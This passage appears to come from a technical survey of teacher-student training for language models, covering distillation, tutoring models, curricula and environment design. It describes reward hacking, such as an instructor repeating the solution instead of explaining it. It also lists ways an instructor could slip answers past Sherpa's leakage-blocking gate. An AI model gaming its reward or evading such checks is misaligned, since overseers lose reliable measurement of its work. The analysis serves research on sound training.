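Yu and colleagues call the loops "student-induced teacher hacking". Tiapkin and colleagues had earlier introduced the term "teacher hacking", with a different meaning, in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (2025). In their work, the instructor is an imperfect copy of a better source, called the oracle. As *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* summarises the result, a learner can end up further from the oracle as it imitates the instructor more closely on a fixed set of data. It has begun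 to learn the instructor's errors as well as its knowledge.

In the earlier sense, the learner absorbs errors the instructor had from the start. In the later sense, the learner's own text changes what the instructor predicts, and an instructor that does well on ordinary text can still fail. Tiapkin and colleagues found that generating fresh data during training largely prevented their kind of hacking, but in on-policy distillation, fresh text from the learner allows the loops to develop.

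### Changing which text gets a score

The simplest fix for runaway answers is to exclude them from training. Cui and colleagues kept the instructor and the data the same but ignored every answer that reached the length limit. Average accuracy on four sets of competition problems rose from 10.16% to 13.24%, even though only about a tenth of the answers still contributed to training. With two larger instructors, the gains were 0.51 and 2.58 percentage points.

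Starting from a learner that had first trained on worked solutions worked better. This learner rarely wrote the long, repetitive answers that the instructor scored highly, never collapsed, and reached 16.38%. Some of this advantage probably comes from its being a stronger model to begin with. Both repairs only keep the worst answers away from the instructor and leave its scoring unchanged, so a different kind of bad answer with a high score could still spread.

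Yu and colleagues instead concentrate training on the places where the two models disagree. Training on only the 60% of positions where the models agreed most raised average accuracy from 6.87% to 7.18%, while training on only the 20% where they agreed least raised it to 14.58%. Their full method, TIDE, treats two kinds of disagreement separately. For tokens that the learner overuses, it replaces the score a with 2(e^(a/2) − 1), which always stays above −2. A score of −1.79 becomes −1.18, and a score of −10 becomes −1.99. For tokens that the learner neglects, it takes the instructor's most probable candidates and raises their probability directly, even if the learner has not written them. Accuracy rose to about 20%, and the average answer became less than a third as long.

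*Teaching a Moving Student* (Tencent, 2026) addresses a different weakness. As the learner changes, it stops writing the kind of text it wrote at first, so it gets no more scores on that text, even if it still has more to learn from them. The paper measured this with a learner of 0.6 billion parameters and an instructor of 4 billion. After 40 updates, 99% of the sampled openings from the learner's original answers had become less probable. The divergence between the two models on those openings had fallen only from 0.77 to 0.45, so the learner still had plenty to learn there.

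The researchers then continued training from the same point for 20 more updates with three different sources of text. Accuracy was 26.5% with fresh answers, 26.2% with a fixed set of recent answers, and 29.4% with a fixed set of the learner's original answers. The benefit therefore came from returning to early text rather than from reusing stored text. Training on current answers first and original ones later gave 30.6%, compared with 27.2% for the reverse order.

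R-OPD starts by training on fresh answers. Once two comparisons in a row show that the average gradient changes no more from one round to the next than it varies within a round, R-OPD switches to the stored original answers for the rest of training. The table shows the gain over training on fresh answers throughout, in percentage points averaged over eight mathematics tests.

| Learner | Answers of up to 16,000 tokens | Answers of up to 32,000 tokens |
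|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 2.25 | 4.44 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 2.81 | 6.15 |

DAgger doesn't have this problem because it retrains on all the data it has collected. The gains from replay also depend on how long answers are allowed to be. In the comparison of sources, replay raised the average answer length from about 8,300 to 12,100 tokens, and most of the improvement appeared only at the higher limit. In the comparison of orders, the reverse order was more accurate when answers were limited to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. Longer answers were a symptom of collapse in the other experiments, but here they came with higher accuracy, so length alone doesn't show whether training has gone wrong.

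### Preparing the instructor

These repairs all leave the instructor unchanged. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, the researchers first trained the instructor to finish the learner's partial answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The instructor could not delete anything the learner had written. For comparison, they trained a second copy in the ordinary way, on complete problems.

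They then used each instructor to train a 1.7-billion-parameter learner. In one version, the instructor only scored the learner's text. In the other, it could also take over for a short stretch when its most probable next word signalled a change of mind and none of the learner's five most probable words did. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics tests.

| Instructor | Instructor alone | Instructor finishing the learner's answers | Learner, scores only | Learner, scores and takeover |
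|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.80% | 53.66% | 39.96% | 45.33% |
| Trained on complete problems | 61.60% | 54.15% | 39.37% | 45.35% |
| Trained on partial answers | 60.20% | 56.70% | 41.26% | 47.65% |

Ordinary training improved the instructor's problem solving by nearly 4 points but did not improve its teaching. Training on partial answers made it a slightly worse solver than ordinary training did, but its learner improved by about 2 points in both versions. The paper's headline gain of 8.28 points compares the top result in the table with the ordinary instructor's scores-only result, so most of it comes from takeover. The 2-point gain is small, but with takeover it appeared in all three repeated runs. Part of it also carried over to a 0.6-billion-parameter learner whose answers the instructor had never practised on.

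Zhan and colleagues adjust the instructor more directly. They continue training it with a reward for solving the task and a term that measures how far it diverges from a model standing in for the learner. When the term penalises divergence, the instructor becomes easier to learn from, and its learners do better than learners trained by ordinary distillation. If they reward divergence instead, the instructor keeps its own accuracy, but the performance of learners trained on its outputs collapses. They propose rewarding divergence as a way to protect the instructor against copying.

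### Judging an instructor by the update it causes

If neither skill nor agreement identifies a good instructor, the remaining option is to look at how its scores change the learner. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao, 2026) gives an exact condition for this. A good instructor is one whose scores update the learner's parameters in the direction of the gradient of the learner's expected reward. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that reward fastest.

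One instructor that meets the condition gives each action a probability proportional to

p(learner) × exp(A/β),

where A is the action's advantage for the learner and β sets how far the instructor may depart from the learner's present behaviour. The advantage assumes that the learner itself carries on afterwards, which avoids the problem with skilled players' advice in Pac-Man.

The earlier two-door example, with a prize of 10 and a penalty of 1 for reading the sign, shows what the condition rules out. Suppose the learner opens the left door, opens the right door or reads the sign with equal probability, and always follows the sign after reading it. Opening either door then earns 5 on average and reading the sign earns 9, so reading the sign has an advantage of +2.67 and opening either door has an advantage of −1.33.

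If an instructor that can see the prize reads the sign only 1% of the time, a learner that reads it scores log(0.01/0.33) = −3.5, so training discourages the learner's best action. With β = 2, the instructor in the formula would read the sign 79% of the time, so reading it would score +0.86 and opening a door immediately would score −1.14.

Nobody can compute this instructor exactly for a language model, because that would require knowing how well the learner would do after every possible token. Ardywibowo and colleagues therefore use an approximation, JOLT. One model plays both roles, and as instructor it also receives privileged information such as a worked solution. The instructor's reward is its own success minus a penalty for diverging from the learner, much like the reward Messikommer and colleagues gave their robot instructors. The learner trains on the instructor's scores. The theoretical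 guarantee covers only an ideal instructor and a fixed learner, so it doesn't extend to JOLT, where the two roles share parameters and every update to one changes the other.

The table compares JOLT with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner gets only the final result of each attempt, and with scores from a privileged copy not trained as an instructor. MATH is a set of competition problems, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and AppWorld tests the use of simulated apps over many steps.

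| Training method | MATH | LiveCodeBench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on results | 68.4% | 46.1% | 62.2% |
| Scores from an untrained privileged copy | 61.2% | 45.3% | 29.5% |
| JOLT | 72.1% | 47.6% | 51.9% |
| JOLT plus the learner's own results | 72.6% | 49.1% | 72.1% |

Training the instructor clearly helps, since JOLT beats the untrained copy on all three tests. JOLT's lead over ordinary reinforcement learning is less certain. On MATH, that lead is about as large as the standard deviation between reinforcement learning runs, which was 3.7 points. The LiveCodeBench scores come from the same 131 problems used in training, though some test cases were held back.

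On long tasks, the instructor's scores did not replace the task's own reward. On AppWorld, JOLT scored 10 points below ordinary reinforcement learning and beat it only when the learner also received its own results. The pattern was the same on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, with one training run per method. Before training, the model solved 5.2% of tasks at the first attempt. It solved 2.8% after training on the untrained copy's scores, 6.6% with JOLT, 8.3% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 11.0% with JOLT plus the learner's own results.

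Ardywibowo and colleagues compared each method's updates with an estimate of the learner's true reward gradient, and the results suggest why the combination works. Updates from final results were right on average but varied widely from one batch to the next. Updates from the untrained copy varied little but pointed further from the true gradient as training went on. JOLT's updates were almost as steady as the untrained copy's and stayed closer to the true gradient.

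## Explaining and tutoring in language

A score shows how good an attempt was, while an explanation can also show why it failed and what to try next. But an explanation may also contain the answer. An instructor rewarded for the learner's test results can then succeed by giving answers away, as with task E in the earlier example, a problem researchers call answer leakage.

### Solving and teaching

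Developers usually choose a language model as an instructor because it solves problems well. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) compared two instructors, both starting from the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one with ordinary reinforcement learning to solve problems and the other to explain solutions it was given. They then trained fresh copies of the model to imitate the written reasoning of one instructor or the other, and trained those copies further with reinforcement learning.

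The solver's learner averaged 38.6% on three tests of mathematics and science, slightly less than the 40.8% of a copy that skipped imitation. The explainer's learner averaged 50.5%. When GPT-4.1-mini tidied the solver's reasoning first, the solver's learner reached 43.9%, so poor presentation was part of the problem. The comparison between solver and explainer isn't quite even, because the explainer had also trained briefly on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters.

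Rewarding a model for correct answers does not train it to write steps that a weaker model can follow. Cetin and colleagues found that R1's reasoning sometimes referred to a calculator, which the learner did not have.

Results for the tutoring model that Xu and colleagues trained with Sherpa support the same conclusion. MathTutorBench, a set of tests for mathematics tutors, measures problem solving separately from the quality of replies to students, which it scores by how often an automatic judge prefers the model's reply to a human teacher's. Training raised the model's problem-solving accuracy only from 92.1% to 93.2%, but raised its average reply score from 52.5% to 79.2%. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved problems more accurately than the trained model, at 97.6%, but had a lower reply score, at 72.4%.

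A tutor's ability to solve problems still helps. Xu and colleagues' simulated learners reached 70.1% when tutored by Gemini, which had no special training as a tutor, and about the same when tutored by the trained Sherpa model.

### Explaining a known answer

Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI call their instructors Reinforcement-Learned Teachers. The instructor receives a question with its correct solution and writes an explanation that leads from one to the other. It doesn't have to discover the solution, so a small model can explain problems that it couldn't solve.

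To calculate the reward, the training program puts the explanation between the question and the solution and gives the whole text to another 7-billion-parameter model, which stands in for the learner. This model writes nothing. The program uses only the probabilities it assigns to the tokens, and computes

R = S − λK.

S is the average log-probability of the solution's tokens, given the question and the explanation. It is high when the explanation makes the correct solution easy to predict. K is the average KL divergence between the instructor and the learner model over the explanation's tokens. To compute K, the instructor is given the solution, but the learner model is given only the question and the explanation so far. Cetin and colleagues set λ to 3. They also add 0.01 times the lowest log-probability to S and 0.01 times the largest divergence to K, so that averaging does not hide one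 very bad token.

Without K, the instructor could get a high reward by copying the solution into the explanation. Suppose the answer is 42 and the explanation begins by stating it. The instructor might give "42" a probability of 0.9, while the learner model, given only the question, might give it 0.01. If all other tokens count as a single alternative, the divergence for that token is about 3.8. If "42" comes at the end of a clear derivation instead, the learner model might give it a probability of 0.8, which reduces the divergence to about 0.04.

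In a 1,000-token explanation, a divergence of 3.8 at one token adds only 0.004 to the average, while the extra term for the largest divergence adds another 0.038. Messikommer and colleagues penalised their robot instructors in a similar way because those instructors also acted on information their learners lacked.

When Cetin and colleagues removed K from the reward, the instructor learned to repeat the solution as its explanation. Learners trained on these explanations averaged 34.1%, compared with 39.2% before any training and 49.5% with the full reward. When they removed only the extra terms for the worst tokens, explanations became nearly twice as long as R1's, with many repeated steps, but learners still averaged 47.4%.

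The reward is still a proxy, because calculating it doesn't involve training a learner. To test it, Cetin and colleagues had the instructor write 16 explanations for each question before its reinforcement learning. They ranked each question's explanations by reward, grouped them by rank into 16 training sets, and trained a new learner on each set. The correlation between reward rank and the learners' performance was above 0.89.

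This is good evidence that the reward can sort explanations written before the instructor trained on it. It is weaker evidence about whether it still can after that training, because a proxy can work well on ordinary text and fail on text written to raise it. The results of learners taught by the fully trained instructor are better evidence on that question.

### A small instructor against a large one

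The table compares learners that imitated the 7-billion-parameter explainer with learners that imitated R1's reasoning after another model had cleaned it up. Both groups used the same questions. The figures are average accuracies on AIME 2024, MATH 500 and GPQA Diamond.

| Learner | Training examples | Before training | Taught by R1 | Taught by the explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1,000 | 39.2% | 42.4% | 47.4% |
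| 7 billion parameters | 17,000 | 39.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 1,000 | 53.2% | 65.6% | 71.4% |
| 32 billion parameters | 17,000 | 53.2% | 71.5% | 73.2% |

Sakana AI reports 26.3% against 18.9% for the smaller learner. These seem to be relative improvements over the untrained learner, not accuracies.

The explainer's lead with 17,000 examples is small. Its 3.3-point lead on AIME 2024 is a single problem, since the test has only 30 problems and each learner answered each one once. Most of the smaller learner's advantage comes from GPQA Diamond, where it answered about nine more of the 198 questions correctly. The lead with 1,000 examples is more convincing, at 5 to 6 points for both sizes of learner.

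The small instructor had trained briefly on reasoning from R1, the large instructor, and the model that stood in for the learner had also trained on that reasoning. The results therefore show that a small model can turn known solutions into very good training material, but not that it could have done so without a larger model's help.

### Tutoring and then testing

A Reinforcement-Learned Teacher writes a single explanation and gets no reply. In Sherpa, the instructor holds a conversation with the learner and can change its approach. The instructor is Qwen3-8B and the learner is Qwen3-1.7B, and each lesson has three stages:

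1. In preparation, the instructor solves the problem privately and keeps its solution for reference.
2. In tutoring, it sends the learner up to ten messages and reads the replies.
3. In testing, the learner attempts the same problem eight times with the conversation in view. The program compares its accuracy with eight attempts made without the conversation.

The instructor's reward is the difference in accuracy. Xu and colleagues took their problems from MATH and removed those the instructor couldn't solve or the learner could solve unaided. This left 759 for training and 528 for testing.

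They wanted the instructor to adapt to different learners, so they created seven types. One accepts any style of teaching, while each of the others requires a specific kind, such as a diagnosis of its last attempt, a single worked step or a comparison of two approaches. Prompting alone failed to give the small model these preferences. It was supposed to reply with only a complaint when the teaching did not suit it, but it did so just 28.9% of the time and usually kept working on the problem instead.

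Xu and colleagues therefore use another language model to check each of the instructor's messages before it reaches the learner. If a message doesn't match the learner's preference, the model blocks it and the instructor receives a scripted complaint.

The table gives the learner's accuracy after tutoring. Its accuracy without tutoring was 36%. "Familiar types" are the four used in Sherpa's diverse training, and "new types" are the other three. PedagogicalRL is an earlier method that Xu and colleagues trained for comparison.

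| Instructor | Familiar types | New types | All types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.1% | 47.9% | 48.6% |
| PedagogicalRL | 55.4% | 49.1% | 52.7% |
| Sherpa, one undemanding type | 54.8% | 48.3% | 52.0% |
| Sherpa, four diverse types | 72.0% | 65.1% | 69.0% |

The last result is fairly stable, with three training runs averaging 68.9% and a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The improvement came both from more messages passing the gate, up from 44.6% to 57.4%, and from the messages becoming more useful. After one accepted message, the learner's accuracy rose by 24.7 points with the trained instructor and by 4.1 points with the untrained one.

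The benefit carried over to other learners. Llama-3.1-8B reached 53.5% accuracy with the instructor trained on diverse types, 37.5% with the untrained instructor, and 33.1% with the instructor trained on one undemanding type.

Xu and colleagues also asked 96 high-school teachers to compare replies from the trained and untrained instructors. The replies continued 80 real tutoring conversations, each of which had four versions ending with different student requests. The teachers preferred the trained instructor in 728 of 960 judgements and the untrained one in 187, with 45 ties. Excluding ties, they preferred the trained instructor 79.6% of the time. Some teachers who preferred the untrained instructor thought the trained one's explanations could be overwhelming.

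Experienced teachers judged how good single replies looked, and their judgements do not show how much any student learned. The students' requests were also explicit, so a good reply depended more on following instructions than on working out what the student needed.

### Giving away the answer

Sherpa's reward gives the instructor an especially strong incentive to leak the answer, because the learner takes its test on the same problem the instructor has discussed. Xu and colleagues tell the instructor not to reveal the answer and enforce this with a second gate. A language model finds every number in a message, calculates every expression made only of numbers, and blocks the message if any result equals the correct answer. If the answer is 42, the gate should block both "42" and "6 × 7".

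The rule leaves several ways through:

- The instructor can write "x/6 = 7", which leaves a single step for the learner.
- It can give the two digits of the answer in separate messages, because the gate checks one message at a time.
- It can state an answer that isn't a number, such as an algebraic formula.

Taken literally, the rule also blocks harmless messages, such as telling the learner to divide both sides by 2 when the answer is 2. These examples follow from the rule's wording. Xu and colleagues do not report that their instructor exploited them, and a language model may not apply the rule literally.

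The gate is designed to allow partial solutions, since worked steps are a normal part of teaching. But the reward still favours giving away as much as the gate allows. Showing nine steps of a ten-step solution may raise the learner's score more than a hint would, while leaving the learner less to work out. The large gain after one accepted message could therefore come from clearer teaching, fuller solutions or both, and the accuracy figures are not enough to tell which. Neither gate checks the mathematics, so a mistaken or deliberately misleading message can also reach the learner, although it will probably lower the instructor's reward.

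A blocked message uses up one of the ten turns but carries no separate penalty. Xu and colleagues tried subtracting a penalty whenever a message failed either gate.

| Penalty for a blocked message | Learner's accuracy | Quality of replies on MathTutorBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| 0.25 | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| 0.5 | 57.5% | 66.0% |

The penalties made the instructor's replies worse, and the larger penalty also reduced the learner's accuracy. Since the penalties applied to both gates, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if only leakage were penalized.

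Sherpa normally gives blocked messages no credit. Giving every message in a conversation equal credit made little difference to accuracy (58.6% after 500 updates, compared with 59.5% in the standard version), but conversations averaged 8.1 turns instead of 5.0. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rewarding the learner's improvement, while withholding credit from blocked messages mainly reduces the computation needed for training.

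PedagogicalRL, which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues introduced in 2025, handles leakage differently. According to Xu and colleagues, its reward combines the learner's success with language models' judgments of whether the instructor was helpful and whether it leaked the answer. A judge model can flag an answer written as a formula, or a solution that leaves the learner nothing to do. It can also miss a brief disclosure or penalize a legitimate intermediate step. Because the judge's output affects the reward, the instructor may learn to produce responses that the judge rates highly without teaching better.

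PedagogicalRL's learners reached 52.7% accuracy, about the same as learners taught by the Sherpa instructor that was trained on one undemanding type of learner. This suggests that most of Sherpa's advantage in learner accuracy comes from training on diverse learners rather than from how it blocks answers. However, that same Sherpa instructor scored higher on MathTutorBench, with 73.4% against PedagogicalRL's 63.2%. Both comparisons come from Sherpa's developers, who trained their own version of PedagogicalRL.

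### Help that disappears with the conversation

Because Sherpa's learner is frozen, it does better only while the conversation is in its context, so the reward does not measure lasting learning.

Explanations that help a learner in context can even harm its lasting learning. In their experiment without K, Cetin and colleagues trained the instructor only to make the solution more predictable with the explanation in view. Learners that then trained on its explanations became worse at solving new problems than they were before.

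Testing the learner on a different problem would make a leaked answer less useful, but the learner could still depend on having the conversation available. A more direct measure would be to train the learner on the conversation, then test it on new problems without the conversation. That would require at least one learner update for every conversation the reward compares, which takes a lot of compute. Cetin and colleagues trained their learners and tested them without the explanations, but only to evaluate the finished instructor and its reward, not to compute that reward.

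### Does the instructor model the learner?

A good human tutor works out what a student doesn't know and teaches that. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models choose lessons this way. In their task, a learner moves down a network of points connected by paths and collects the reward at each point it visits. It knows only some of the paths and takes the best route it can find. The instructor sees the whole network and the learner's route, and can reveal one path.

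In one example, the learner takes a route with rewards of 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 4. Another path leads from the second reward to a reward of 3. The instructor can infer that the learner didn't know about this path, because it would have taken it otherwise. Revealing the path raises the total to 6.

An ideal instructor makes this inference for every set of paths the learner might know. If ζ is the learner's route, the value of revealing path x is

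U(x) = Σ P(T | ζ) [V(T with x) − V(T)],

where the sum runs over every possible set T of known paths, P(T | ζ) is the probability of that set given the route, and V is the best total the learner can earn with it. This is the learner's expected improvement. A simpler instructor could ignore the learner and reveal whichever path connects the largest rewards.

Harootonian and colleagues tested twelve language models, the newest from 2025. The ideal instructor's formula explained most models' choices better than the simpler rules did. Human instructors were more divided, with one group close to the ideal and another relying on shortcuts.

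Asking the models to think about the learner did not reliably improve their teaching. In one condition, they first had to name three paths that the learner probably didn't know, an exercise that had improved people's teaching. The models generally chose sensible paths, but several then taught worse.

Harootonian and colleagues caution that a language model's choices can match the formula even if it has no model of the learner. It might instead have learned a rule that maps routes and rewards directly to good advice, and that rule could fail with learners who behave differently. Their task also provides a complete map of the subject and a learner who always chooses the best route it knows, and a mathematics tutor has neither.

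Sherpa's results also leave the question open. Its instructor learned to suit different learners, but it could read each learner's preferences from scripted complaints. On MathTutorBench, the instructor's score for finding the first mistake in a student's work fell from 37.1% to 30.3% during training. An instructor can therefore get better at raising a learner's score while getting worse at diagnosing the learner's errors.

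### Written feedback from a scarce expert

Written feedback can also train the model that grades the learner. This is useful for tasks such as fiction, where no program can check the result and good judges have little time. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used a strong language model in place of a human expert. Claude Opus 4.1 assessed short stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 assessed plans for AI-safety experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5. Both gave written reasoning and a score for each piece of work.

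The expert was too costly to grade every attempt, so a copy of the learner's own model did most of the grading. Training against this weak grader at first raised the scores the expert gave the learner, but within a few hundred steps only the weak grader's scores were still rising. Ye and Benton therefore paused training at intervals, had the expert grade the learner's latest work, and updated the weak grader with the results.

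The baseline was a learner trained directly on the expert's scores, which required on the order of 100,000 assessments. The table shows what share of that learner's improvement each method achieved and how many times fewer assessments it needed.

| How the grader used the expert's feedback | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| As guidance or examples in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
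| As training data | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Training the grader also achieved the full improvement on stories, using a third as many assessments. Putting the feedback in the prompt did not help with experiment plans, where the grader was already fairly good without it.

The expert's written comments were more useful for training the grader than its scores. A grader trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both, while a grader trained only on the scores stopped being a reliable guide within 200 steps of each update, even with as much data as the most heavily trained version. However, Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Their expert was also a language model that could produce thousands of detailed assessments, and human experts may disagree more and write less.

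## Choosing tasks and designing environments

An instructor that demonstrates, advises, scores or explains usually takes the learner's task as given. An instructor can also choose the task, which shapes what the learner learns without telling it how to behave.

### From a fixed order to an instructor that chooses

Curriculum learning drew wide interest after a 2009 paper by Bengio and colleagues. In its basic form, a designer arranges tasks from easy to hard, and the learner moves on once it has mastered the current one. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017), Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues point out how much work this leaves to the designer, who has to rank the tasks, decide what score counts as mastery, and keep mixing in old tasks so that the learner doesn't forget them. Their instructor makes all three decisions from the learner's scores.

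At each step, the instructor picks one task from a list, the learner trains on it, and the program measures a score. The instructor's reward is this score minus the score from the last time the learner practised the same task. Training such an instructor with reinforcement learning would take many complete training runs, and Matiisen and colleagues wanted to teach the learner in one. They therefore treated the choice as a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards it doesn't know. Here the rewards also change over time, because a task stops producing reward once the learner has mastered it.

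The simplest of their four algorithms keeps a running estimate Q of each task's payoff. After a reward of r, the new estimate is

αr + (1 − α)Q,

where α sets how quickly old rewards fade. The instructor usually picks the task with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks at random so that it can detect when another task begins to pay. Two of the other algorithms fit a straight line to several recent scores and use its slope as the reward, which makes them less sensitive to a single noisy score. In the ideal case, the learner first makes progress on the easiest task, so the instructor concentrates on that. As the learner masters it, the slope flattens and the next task takes over. An easy-to-hard order emerges although nobody specified one.

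An instructor that ranks tasks by slope neglects those the learner is forgetting, because their slopes are negative. Suppose the learner's accuracy has recently fallen from 95% to 80% on two-digit addition, risen from 40% to 50% on three-digit addition, and stayed at zero on nine-digit addition. The instructor would set three-digit sums and let the two-digit skill decay. Matiisen and colleagues rank by the absolute value of the slope, which puts two-digit sums first. An instructor that planned ahead could earn more reward under this rule by letting the learner forget and relearn tasks, but a bandit algorithm only follows recent rewards.

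In the addition experiments, with numbers of up to nine digits, versions that used the absolute value learned faster than the best hand-made curriculum. When the two numbers could differ in length, the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat, and even choosing tasks at random was competitive. Another learner had to cross a series of rooms with walls and lava in the video game Minecraft. It made no progress when it trained only on the hardest maze and slow progress on a random mix. With the instructor, it did about as well as with a hand-tuned schedule, so the main benefit there was to save the designer the tuning.

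A flat learning curve can also mean either that the learner has mastered a task or that it hasn't begun to learn it. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) reports that an algorithm based on how far the learner has mastered each task did significantly better on addition than slope-based instructors. On a set of obstructed mazes, a learner with a slope-based instructor never earned a positive return.

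### Choosing problems for a language model

Keeping a separate estimate for each task works for a short list, but not for 30,000 problems, most of which the learner will rarely see. Gu, Light and colleagues (2026), in *ACTOR-CURATOR*, use a small language model as the instructor. It reads a problem and gives it a weight, so what it learns from one problem can carry over to similar ones. In the main experiments, the instructor has 0.6 billion parameters and the learner 3 billion. Each round of training has four steps:

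1. The program draws a batch of candidate problems.
2. The instructor weights the candidates, and the program samples the training problems according to the weights.
3. The learner attempts each chosen problem several times and updates on the results.
4. The program estimates how much the learner improved on each problem, and the instructor updates to favour problems with larger gains.

The fourth step reuses the attempts already made. For each one, the program divides the updated learner's probability of writing that answer by the old learner's. It multiplies this ratio by the attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for the problem, and then averages the results over the attempts.

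Suppose one of four attempts was correct. The average reward is 0.25, so the advantage is 0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. If the update makes the correct answer 1.2 times as probable and each wrong answer 0.95 times as probable, the estimated improvement is (1.2 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.95 × 0.25)/4, or about 0.047. It would be zero if the update had left the probabilities unchanged, or if all four attempts had failed. The program also divides each estimate by the problem's chance of selection, so that problems the instructor rarely picks are not underweighted.

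This signal is closer to learner improvement than p(1 − p) because it depends on what the update did. The estimates for all problems add up to the learner's total improvement, but each one measures only the gain on its own problem, whatever caused that gain. The estimate for a problem that teaches a widely useful method therefore leaves out the gains it produces on other problems. The program also measures improvement on the same attempts it used for training, so the learner may seem to have improved when it has only become more likely to repeat those answers.

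The table gives the highest percentage accuracy each method reached in the first 100 training steps. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle, Zebra is a logic puzzle, and ARC-1D is a test of finding rules from examples.

| Test | Random choice | Hand-made difficulty groups | Predicted success near 50% | Actor-Curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 44.7 | 58.9 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
| Zebra | 35.1 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 37.6 |
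| ARC-1D | 26.7 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 36.4 |
| MATH500 | 83.0 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

The ARC-1D result is the most impressive. The headline gain of 28.6% on AIME is relative, and amounts to solving nine of 30 problems instead of seven. On MATH500, random choice did best. Reporting peak scores also favors methods whose scores fluctuate. Still, on all five tests, Actor-Curator beat the method that aims for a 50% success rate. It also did better than a version of itself whose instructor was rewarded for the average size of the advantages, which is highest at a 50% success rate too. The instructor added about 9% to training time.

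### Environment design as a game

Some instructors build the task instead of picking it from a list. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) starts from an environment with free settings, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and a complete choice of settings is a level. Random settings scatter the blocks and seldom produce anything like a maze. If an instructor is instead rewarded for levels on which the learner fails, its surest way to earn the reward is to wall off the goal. The learner then learns nothing, as with the impossible task in the earlier five-task example.

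Their method, PAIRED, rewards the instructor for the learner's regret. Calculating regret requires the best achievable return, which nobody knows, so PAIRED trains a second learner as a yardstick:

1. The instructor designs a level.
2. Both learners attempt it several times.
3. The program subtracts the first learner's return from the second learner's to estimate regret.
4. The instructor and the second learner update to raise this difference, and the first learner updates to lower it.

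In PAIRED, the instructor gets the most reward on levels that the second learner solves and the first does not. It gets none on impossible levels, because both learners fail. As the first learner catches up, the levels that used to produce reward stop doing so, and the instructor has to find harder ones. Dennis and colleagues found that PAIRED's learners did better in unfamiliar environments than learners trained on random levels or by an instructor rewarded for the learner's failure.

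PAIRED is based on the minimax-regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed for decisions under ignorance. The rule selects the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. The learner follows this rule if the agents reach an equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own policy. Dennis and colleagues prove that the learner then solves every solvable level, as long as some single policy can solve them all and the rewards for success and failure are far enough apart.

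For example, suppose success pays between 8 and 10 and failure between 0 and 1. A policy that solves every solvable level has a regret of at most 2 on those levels and at most 1 on impossible ones. A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least 7 there, because it earned at most 1 and could have earned at least 8, so the rule never selects it. Judging policies by their lowest return could still select such a policy, because an impossible level gives every policy a failing score.

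The proof concerns true regret, but the accuracy of PAIRED's estimate depends on how well the second learner performs. If a level is solvable but neither learner can solve it, the estimate is zero, and the instructor has no more reason to set it than an impossible level. Two learners that fail on the same solvable levels could therefore stop improving while the estimated regret stayed misleadingly low.

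PAIRED estimates regret more accurately by comparing the second learner's best attempt, rather than its average, with the first learner's average. If success earns a reward of 1 and both learners solve a level half the time, comparing their averages gives an estimated regret of zero. With four attempts, the second learner succeeds at least once 94% of the time, so using its best attempt gives an average estimate of 0.44, close to the true regret of 0.5. This doesn't help on levels where the second learner always fails.

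True regret can also mislead. In the two-door puzzle without a sign, regret compares the learner with a policy that always opens the correct door on that level. If the prize is worth 10, a learner that has to guess has an average regret of 5. No training can reduce this, but the instructor still earns a reward for setting the puzzle. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) describe this as one of several problems with the approach in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*. They also note that PAIRED's agents are not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium the proof assumes, and think they are unlikely to reach it with neural networks.

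### What the regret estimates measure

Many later methods dropped both the second learner and the trained designer. Prioritised Level Replay generates levels at random, estimates the learner's regret on each, and stores the levels with the highest estimates for further practice. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels. Both estimate regret using the learner's value function, which predicts the learner's return. One common estimate, MaxMC, is the best return so far on a level minus the predicted return. Another, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which results were better than predicted.

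Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked whether these estimates pick out useful levels. They used four test environments:

- a simulated robot that finds its way to a goal with a laser range sensor;
- four such robots sharing the same space;
- Minigrid, a grid maze in which the learner sees only a small area ahead;
- XLand-Minigrid, a grid world whose rules and goals vary from task to task.

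Across 2,500 levels collected for the single robot, with success rates p spread evenly from 0 to 1, MaxMC showed no correlation with the learnability score p(1 − p) and a slight correlation with the success rate. Positive value loss was weakly related to learnability, but so noisy that it also gave high scores to levels the robot had already mastered.

The levels that each method stored for practice show the consequences. The table gives averages over training. The highest possible learnability score is 0.25.

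| Levels | Average learnability | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised Level Replay, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% |
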